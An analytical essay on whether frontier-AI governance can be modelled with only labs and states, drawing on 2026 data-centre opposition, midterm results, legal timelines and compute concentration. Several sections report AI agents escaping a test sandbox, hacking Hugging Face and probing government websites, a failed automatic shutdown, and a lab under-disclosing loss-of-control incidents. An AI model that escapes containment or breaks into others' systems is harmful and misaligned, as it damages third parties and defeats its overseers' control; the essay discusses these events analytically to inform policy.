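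Other evidence suggests that the issue moved few votes between parties. According to CBS News, most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Reason notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them. (Reason is a libertarian magazine that favours building data centres, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlash.) Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more likely to try the message.

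If Reason is right, the public changed what politicians promised before anyone voted, and comparing winners with losers would miss most of the effect.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the same elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

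Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier developers, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Advertisements from its network attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. The result of a crowded primary has too many causes to be good evidence about one issue, but the industry funders evidently thought that Democratic voters cared more about immigration enforcement than AI, or that voters would side with Bores on AI. Either way, they were trying to win a dispute over frontier AI without debating it in public.

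*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose campaign benefited from $4.5 million in AI money, lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reports her defeat and finds that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI.

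That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because we don't know what share of House Republicans had such records. If 80% did, a random 15 would include 12 on average, and 13 or more about 40% of the time. Republicans were also hurt by President Trump's approval, which was between 32% and 36% in the autumn polls that EconoTimes cites, and candidates backed by AI money would have lost some of these races anyway. The midterms are good evidence that money couldn't keep data centres from becoming an election issue, but poor evidence that voters punished anyone over frontier AI.

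### The case for keeping frontier AI quiet

Some people who work on AI policy think low salience is worth preserving. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once the public cares about some aspect of AI, policy on it depends less on the merits and more on the general political mood. If unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Politicians will connect AI to issues they already fight about, such as corporate power or child safety. Support for an AI policy can then grow or fall sharply for unrelated reasons, such as a change in grocery prices.

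Leicht thinks public salience is useful in some cases. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, can't pass without public pressure. A noisy coalition can also block policies effectively, and he cites the fight over the federal moratorium on state AI laws. The coalition's members only had to agree that they disliked the proposal, and they agreed much less about what should replace it.

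He thinks frontier safety regulation and international treaties are different because a slightly wrong version could be worse than nothing. Heavy-handed rules might lead labs to keep their best systems for internal use, where the public has even less influence over them. He therefore advises labs and safety advocates to settle such questions through quiet compromise, and believes they have enough money and access to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

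The evidence on mobilisation partly supports him. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build demand for broad safeguards by campaigning on jobs and children, since extinction doesn't move people. But people who get involved because of an everyday worry may not go on to demand broader safeguards. Someone who joins a campaign about chatbots harming teenagers will probably want rules about that. In 2026, anger about electricity bills led to restrictions on data centres but no obvious demand for testing models before release.

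Battiston and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with his argument. Political narratives did change what people wanted, as he would expect, but they reduced support for extreme petitions, which is a reason to doubt that making AI political always strengthens the populists he worries about. The defeat of the moratorium also fits his argument poorly. The coalition against it was vague and had mixed motives, yet its success left room for California's fairly precise law on frontier developers.

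Leicht says that the democratic objection to his advice keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to work on a problem during their term, and that the public can then judge what they did. He would like them to have until at least the 2028 presidential election, which he calls "buying some time".

Representative government often works this way, and few voters expect to follow the details of banking supervision. But voters can judge a record only if they know about it, and candidates who have agreed to talk about something else won't tell them. Most of the people with the money to keep the subject quiet come from the industry and advocacy groups, and nobody elected them. The answer also depends on voters in 2028 still being able to reverse a bad decision, which is doubtful if frontier AI advances as fast as it does in some of these models.

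### Whether a quiet public is still an actor

Leicht's advice creates a problem for anyone who uses low salience to justify a two-actor model. Nobody would spend money to keep the public quiet if its silence made no difference. Critics go further and say that he already treats publics as actors. That doesn't quite follow, since an engineer can plan to keep a river within its banks without believing that the river has aims. But his advice does show that salience changes with what labs, politicians and advocates do. Salience is therefore endogenous and fails the constant-effect condition.

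Suppose, as an invented example, that a modest safety law would cost the labs 2 units of profit, and a harsh one, passed after a public outcry, would cost them 10. If the labs refuse the modest law, an outcry follows with probability *p*. Refusing therefore costs them 10*p* on average, so they accept the modest law whenever *p* is above 0.2. At *p* = 0.3 they accept it and the outcry never comes. An observer would see labs and officials agreeing on a law while voters ignored the subject, but a model that leaves out the public (*p* = 0) predicts that the labs would have refused.

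Leicht seems to have something like this in mind when he tells the industry that refusing to compromise will drive its opponents to populism. But the example also exposes a tension in his advice, because labs that can keep the public quiet may have no reason to compromise. Suppose they can spend 0.5 units to cut *p* from 0.3 to 0.1. Their total expected loss from refusing the law is then 1.5, less than the 2 they would lose by accepting it, so they spend the 0.5 and refuse. Leicht could reply that salience will rise eventually whatever anyone spends, so the labs can only postpone the threat. Whether postponing it is worthwhile depends on how much they value a few years without regulation.

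A modeller could handle all of this with a rule for how *p* changes, without making the public a player. The advocates are harder to leave out because they have aims and choose among options. Leicht addresses them directly, criticising them for winning over Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and asking them to stop raising salience where precision matters. A model of how Congress will regulate frontier labs should probably include them even if most voters never think about frontier AI. For a narrower question, such as whether a lab will release a finished model next month, low salience is still a good reason to leave out both the public and the advocates, as long as the release is unlikely to attract voters' attention.

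## The speed of key decisions

The argument from speed is that the public may be too slow to affect frontier AI, even if it cares a great deal about it. Voters choose a government every few years, and a lawsuit can outlast the AI system that prompted it. A lab, however, can start, stop or release a system within days.

1. The decisions that matter most for frontier AI take hours to weeks, and few people outside the lab know about them at the time.
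2. Elections, laws and lawsuits take months to years.
3. An actor that can move only after a decision can't affect it.
4. A model of those decisions can therefore leave out anyone who acts through elections, laws or lawsuits.

According to this defense, slow actors have a negligible effect. OpenAI's record in 2026 mostly supports the defense's claims about timing. The weak point is the assumption that an actor must move first to have influence, since people often change what they do now because of what a court or a voter might do later.

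### Why law arrives late

The worry that technology changes faster than law is older than frontier AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, a society could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant later called the gap between technical and legal change the pacing problem.

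California's frontier AI law is a good example. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's first bill on frontier models and signed a softer one the next year. Wiener introduced the first bill in February 2024, and the second took effect nearly two years later, on January 1, 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new law didn't require OpenAI to report this, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has 15 days to notify a state emergency office and doesn't have to tell the public.

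Older laws partly filled the gap. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither is specific to AI, so he didn't have to wait for a new statute.

The more recent version of the argument concerns AI that does AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that automating this research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within about a year of the first AI that outperforms the best programmers. California sued four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.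 If research were running at ten times its usual speed, 40 months of ordinary progress would happen in those four months, and the suit would concern long-obsolete systems.

### How long decisions took in 2026

On September 20, a research model at OpenAI got limited internet access from an environment meant to keep it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

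On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then but restarted by the end of the month. On September 28, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

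| Decision | Who made it | How long it took | Who else could have intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run (September 20) | OpenAI staff | Under three hours from the alert | Nobody outside OpenAI knew about it |
| Keep the most capable models paused | OpenAI | Began the same day and lasted 11 days | Outsiders, but only after about five days |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Not public | Employees and a safety committee of OpenAI's charity |
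| Reveal who was behind the July attack | OpenAI | Five days after Hugging Face disclosed it | Investigators, had they traced it first |
| Sue over the attack (November 16) | California's attorney general | Four months from Hugging Face's disclosure | Judges, or OpenAI by settling |
| Pass California's frontier AI law | Legislature and governor | Nearly two years from the first bill | Voters, campaigners and labs |
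| Build a large data centre | Companies, utilities and local authorities | Usually years | Residents, regulators and courts |

In this table, OpenAI made the fast decisions and governments made most of the slow ones. This is a problem for defenders of a lab-and-state model, because excluding voters for being too slow would also exclude legislatures, courts and attorneys general. The model would then include only lab executives and perhaps a president with a few advisers, much like RAND's exercises. The president did have time to act in September. In the week that OpenAI's pause became public, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

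In July, even OpenAI was too slow to stop its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. By California's account, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face's security team stopped it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were carrying it out. If we chose whom to model by speed alone, a model of those days would include Hugging Face and the AI agents but not OpenAI's executives. The executives still belong in it because they were responsible for how the company ran and monitored its tests. People who act even more slowly could belong in it for the same kind of reason.

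### Who outside the lab had a part

This defence depends on the secrecy of key decisions as much as on their speed. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but only if someone knows about the decision and asks the judge to block it.

OpenAI delayed or withheld disclosure of many incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, after which on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The public learned of this two months later. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another incident that OpenAI withheld while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. In June, an agent also got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, and the authorities learned of it only in September. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told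 investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

Outsiders were still the first to report the most important incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models five days later. In September Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. In both cases the agents had reached somebody else's systems, whereas a training run that stays inside a lab leaves no victim to report it. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to omit outsiders from a model of research than from a model of accidents.

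OpenAI later said that it began its pause on September 20, five days before it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Condon reports that the pause came hours after those disclosures, which makes it seem like a reaction to bad publicity, but by OpenAI's account only the announcement came after them. If that account is right, outsiders deserve less credit for the pause than Condon's timing suggests.

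Employees have a better claim to influence, at least over GPT-6.1 Astra. After resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman talked to staff earlier in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Outside evaluators had less room to act. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the July attack, but OpenAI had commissioned it and limited it to events between July 7 and 13.

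Two attorneys general may also have influenced these decisions indirectly, because their conditions for OpenAI's restructuring let a safety committee of its charity halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the earlier open letter, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested delays and met no pushback. The conditions took months to negotiate, but the committee can use its veto in days. There is little evidence of the veto's effect, though. The dates of the two delays aren't public, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had any say in the decisions that led to the July attack. The committee consists of part-time board members and has no publicly known staff of its own for overseeing the company.

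### Whether OpenAI adjusted in advance

A firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if a court won't rule for years. Suppose a $20 million precaution would spare a lab a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million in court. The expected liability is $50 million. If the judgment comes three years later and the lab discounts future losses at 10% a year, that liability is worth about $38 million today. The delay reduces the court's influence by about a quarter, but the precaution is still worthwhile.

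A modeller who represents such a court with a parameter therefore shouldn't set it to zero just because courts are slow.

OpenAI's potential losses are very uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If a court instead counted one violation by each defendant for every person misled about safety, and there were a million such people, the penalties would total $5 billion. Bonta also wants court orders that would change how the company works, and those could affect every later decision about testing.

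OpenAI showed little sign of fearing liability before July. Its staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning weren't running on the evaluations involved in the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, the prospect of being sued didn't prevent it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

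Most of the early changes also look like a response to the incident itself. OpenAI restricted its frontier models in research environments immediately after the attack, weeks before Alabama subpoenaed it in late August and California announced an investigation in September. In August it attributed its slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. It didn't mention lawsuits, but a company that expects to be in court has good reason not to write that liability motivated it.

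The later changes are harder to classify, because by then OpenAI was under pressure from several sources. Fifteen states told OpenAI in a letter to preserve documents, protect employees who report harmful conduct and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In November OpenAI described a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The prospect of a kill-switch law could explain why OpenAI built this early, but so could the recent failure of its automatic shutdown.

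Better evidence would come from a lab that had no accident of its own but tightened its testing because of OpenAI's legal trouble. Anthropic and Meta don't qualify, since both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. They may have disclosed this because they expected someone to find out, or simply because they checked their records and found it.

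The clearest case of a lab adjusting to slow law came before the attack. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's new law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain argues that this framework is a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, but the July attack came from an internal test. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under California law, so OpenAI had a reason to promise less in it.

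Anticipating the law can make labs less cautious in other ways. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Labs that expect more such suits may avoid agreeing on a pause even if they all want one.

Labs also try to change the law before it applies to them. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) argued that national frameworks could provide safety reviews and testing that a state cannot. This effort suggests that OpenAI expected the rules to arrive early enough to matter.

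### Slow decisions behind fast ones

A lab that has to react faster must settle more of its decisions beforehand. In June, OpenAI staff used their judgement to decide whether to stop an evaluation. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, they were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. The manual stop in September took five times as long as that limit. By November, a frontier research model that reached the internet was supposed to trigger an automatic pause.

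Neither OpenAI's chief executive nor anyone outside the company can intervene in 35 seconds, so the decision that matters is the rule for when the system stops a run, which OpenAI wrote and revised over several months. Employees, legislators and courts have time to influence such a rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If a legislature made this a legal duty, a lab would need the documents before it could make any of the fast decisions in such a run.

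Outsiders can also arrange to be present before a decision comes up. On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards from inside the company. Such an arrangement takes time to negotiate, so the lawsuit probably didn't cause it. The assessors get useful information earlier, but this gives them much less power than a veto would.

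Fast decisions also depend on equipment. In September, heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Safety measures use the same capacity. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers, so with the same capacity, a lab can do only about 83% as much work with monitoring as without it. An executive can choose between research and monitoring in an afternoon, but increasing the total capacity requires new data centres, which need permits and power that other people control.

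### If the acceleration is sudden

Defenders have a good reply to both objections. Expected liability influences a lab only if the lab thinks the court will still have power over it when the judgment comes. In the earlier example, if the lab saw only a 50% chance of that, the liability would be worth about $19 million today, which is less than the $20 million the precaution costs, so the lab would skip the precaution. And if AI can speed up research mostly through better software, the lab already has the chips and electricity it needs, so residents who block its next data centre would be too late to stop the speed-up.

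This reply excludes more actors the more sudden the acceleration is. Gan's racing labs take 18 months to get through the takeoff. California needed four months to sue, so in 18 months a state could file a case and perhaps win a preliminary order, though probably not a final judgment. In a takeoff of a few weeks it could do neither. Some outsiders and employees could still act in time. Staff helped to reverse the firing of Altman within days in November 2023, and in *AI 2027* an insider leaks evidence that the leading company's newest system is misaligned. Labs and states still decide whether the company can keep using the system, but a newspaper story about the leak outrages the public and helps lead the government to put officials on the committee that makes the decision.

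Surprise matters as much as speed. A legislature that expects an acceleration can decide in advance what a lab must do when one starts, such as get outside approval before AI systems take over most of its research. This doesn't work if nobody expects the acceleration or if the lab conceals that it has begun. A lab that expects to become too powerful for the law to constrain might also ignore the requirement, so the legislature would need a way to enforce it early, while the lab still depended on customers, courts and outside suppliers.

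A war game that opens in the middle of a sudden takeoff can reasonably leave out voters and courts, but its starting position still has to reflect what they did earlier. A game about OpenAI, for example, would have to begin with its charity's power to stop a release.

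## The concentration of computing power

Even a public that cares about frontier AI and acts in time might have no means of influencing it, because very few organisations own the equipment needed to train these systems. Roussel and colleagues gave this concentration as a reason for modelling only two players. The full argument has three premises.

1. Frontier AI requires very large amounts of compute.
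2. A few companies control most of that compute, and a few states have authority over those companies.
3. Those who control the compute decide what happens to frontier AI.

If all three premises are true, a model can leave out everyone except labs and states. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario about Europe's future in AI, states that the compute a country controls increasingly determines whether it can build advanced AI and keep its geopolitical leverage. This only partly supports the third premise, because whoever owns all the existing compute decides how it is used now but may still need a local government's permission to build another data center.

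### Who controls the chips

The evidence for the second premise is strong at every stage of the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts its market share at over 80%, while *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI, puts its share of all AI computing capacity at over 60%. The gap probably comes from Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, adding to capacity without selling the chips.

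Nvidia outsources the manufacturing of its chips, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 72.5% of the revenue of companies that make chips designed by other firms, according to TrendForce figures published by DRAMeXchange. Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan. These figures include chips for phones and many other products, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips.

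Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Stage | Who leads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Making chips to other firms' designs | TSMC | 72.5% of revenue |
| Owning AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of AI compute |
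| National control of frontier AI compute | United States | About 75% |
| National control of frontier AI compute | China | About 15% |

The national shares come from MUFG. For training alone, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database. American export controls help keep the gap between the two countries wide. A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

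All of this shows that control of compute is concentrated, but labs don't hold much of that control themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If controlling compute were the criterion for including an actor in a model, Amazon would have a better claim than Anthropic, and TSMC would have a better claim than either. Taiwan would also be included as an actor, instead of appearing only as the site of a possible invasion.

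A defender can reply that suppliers have so far behaved like ordinary sellers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year (a price that also includes part of a second site). A company that rents its chips to a competitor is not using them to decide who may build frontier AI. Labs may also become less dependent on others. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and reach about 80% within five years by increasing their own a third faster than the world total grows.

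### How much compute a frontier model takes

The first premise needs more qualification than it did a year ago. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute went into Claude. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

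An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice it might manage 40% of that, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations over 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 32,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would need about 3% of Anthropic's capacity.

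Better training methods let a lab get more from the same starting point. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan uses them to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add.

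Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Multiplying 4.5 for compute by 6 for software gives a 27-fold yearly improvement, with software contributing 54% of it on a logarithmic scale. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent runs more than that of older ones, software's share is even larger.

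But this doesn't make compute unimportant, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a lab lost half of its research compute and kept the same labour, it would make progress 27% more slowly. The slowdown would be greater where AI systems do much of the labour, because they need chips too. If both compute and labour fell by half, progress would be half as fast.

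Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the two more closely. They forecast the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so this length grows in proportion to compute. However, their assumptions rule out a takeoff driven by software alone, the case where control of new compute would matter least.

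Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the claim that every frontier model needs an enormous training run, but not the claim that a leading lab needs enormous compute overall. Anthropic's spending supports the second claim. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

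The disclosure is a bigger problem for the second premise, because states have planned to use compute to identify which developers to watch. California's law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

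In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10²⁶ operations, since the company's statement covers only most of its released models. Either way, smaller training runs are easier to hide, so a treaty between two states might have to deal with more developers than the two-actor model includes.

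### Where other people can stop a data centre

The third premise fails most obviously when a company wants more compute than it has. Chips have to go somewhere with land, electricity and usually water. A council can refuse to rezone the land, a utility can decline to connect the site, and an environmental agency can withhold a permit for its generators. Each of these is a veto point. If a project needed five approvals and had an independent 90% chance of getting each one, it would get all five only 59% of the time. (Developers choose places where their chances seem better than that.)

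Construction is also much harder for a company to keep secret than a training run. Residents can see the site, and they can read the planning application before digging starts.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks how often local opposition blocks or delays data center projects in the United States. Its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives $156 billion for all of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell from 75 to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch started tracking that quarter.

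Opponents were also getting better organised. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that the number of groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states. By the second quarter it was 843, so growth had nearly stopped.

It's hard to know how many of these projects have been stopped for good. Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed" or give the number of cancellations, and the project-level data is sold separately. Stan's headline uses "blocked" for a figure that includes delays, so it overstates how much was blocked. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered 2023 to March 2025, counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the same split held in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would count as blocked, but opponents have learned a lot since then and the split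 may have changed.

The latest evidence suggests that more projects are stopping altogether. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. The $68 billion figure for the second quarter includes projects that were only delayed, so the two figures don't show a flat trend.

Dollar values are a poor guide to computing capacity. Meta describes its planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, as a $1 billion project of up to 1.4 gigawatts, a price that presumably excludes most of the chips. At that rate, the $130 billion of projects in the first quarter would come to 182 gigawatts, roughly ten times the AI capacity operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If each gigawatt instead cost $40 billion with its chips, the total would be just over 3 gigawatts. Nobody seems to have published a better conversion than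 these two rates.

The counts can overstate or understate the effect of opposition. Developers sometimes apply in several places for a single data centre, so residents may block a project that its developer would have dropped anyway. A company that expects a refusal may never apply. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that governments have begun to restrict data centres before any developer proposes one. New York's governor launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale sites, the very large data centres used for cloud computing and AI. No count of contested projects will include the ones that this moratorium discouraged.

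### The votes of November 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

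Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, says thirteen states held votes on data centers, but most reports, including Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, say ten. Ruddock also reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages supported by Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign, changed their charters to restrict hyperscale development. Several of those measures won more than 70% of the vote.

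These results don't show how a typical American town would vote, even though polls find broad opposition. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that citizens had started more than half of the measures, and places where opponents can organise a petition are likely to be places where they can win. Still, voters can veto a project if they have enough support in the town where a company wants to build, whether or not that town is typical.

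Voters in Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people, went further than a ballot measure and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's data centre. Stanciuc doesn't suggest that the recall cancelled the project. But the recall gives other local officials a personal reason to be careful, which may have more effect across the country than the loss of one site would.

The most important vote for the industry was in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data-centre permits. Six weeks later he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had blamed him for how fast data centres were being built. She wants a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislative session in which lawmakers could pass them ends in mid-2027.

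A moratorium could affect sites under construction in Texas such as Stargate Frontier, which is planned to have 1.8 gigawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, which is planned to have 6.4 and is meant mostly for Anthropic. Nexus Hubbard alone would have more than four times Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 1.4 gigawatts according to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI. Whether a moratorium covers sites already under construction therefore matters far more to Anthropic than the results in all the small towns combined.

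Other states may follow, as Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also support pauses. Georgia's Democrats won control of the commission that regulates its electricity companies for the first time since 1996. That gives opponents influence over the supply of power, a second veto point.

In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, approved a very large data centre for Meta. A party that opposed it came first in the local elections the following March, and the Dutch Senate asked the government to hold off selling state land that the project needed. Meta paused the project within days and abandoned it that summer. Local opposition had helped to stop a project by one of the best-funded companies in the world, without any national AI policy. But the case predates ChatGPT, and the data centre would have served Meta's social networks,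 so it is weak evidence about a race to build frontier AI.

### Whether a lost site means less compute

A defender can reasonably answer all these victories by arguing that residents decide where data centres go, but companies still decide what to do with the compute and seem to be getting plenty of it.

Companies can usually build elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several suppliers at many sites, so after a refusal in Ohio, a supplier may simply look for land in Indiana. Developers can also fight refusals. TechRadar reported that they had begun suing over blocked projects and were already winning some cases. Even if a project is delayed by six months, it still runs for many years afterwards.

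Total computing capacity grew through the early backlash against data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, the year opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects. Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year in the third quarter of 2026, after the record wave of opposition. Nobody has identified a frontier training run that stopped because residents refused a data centre.

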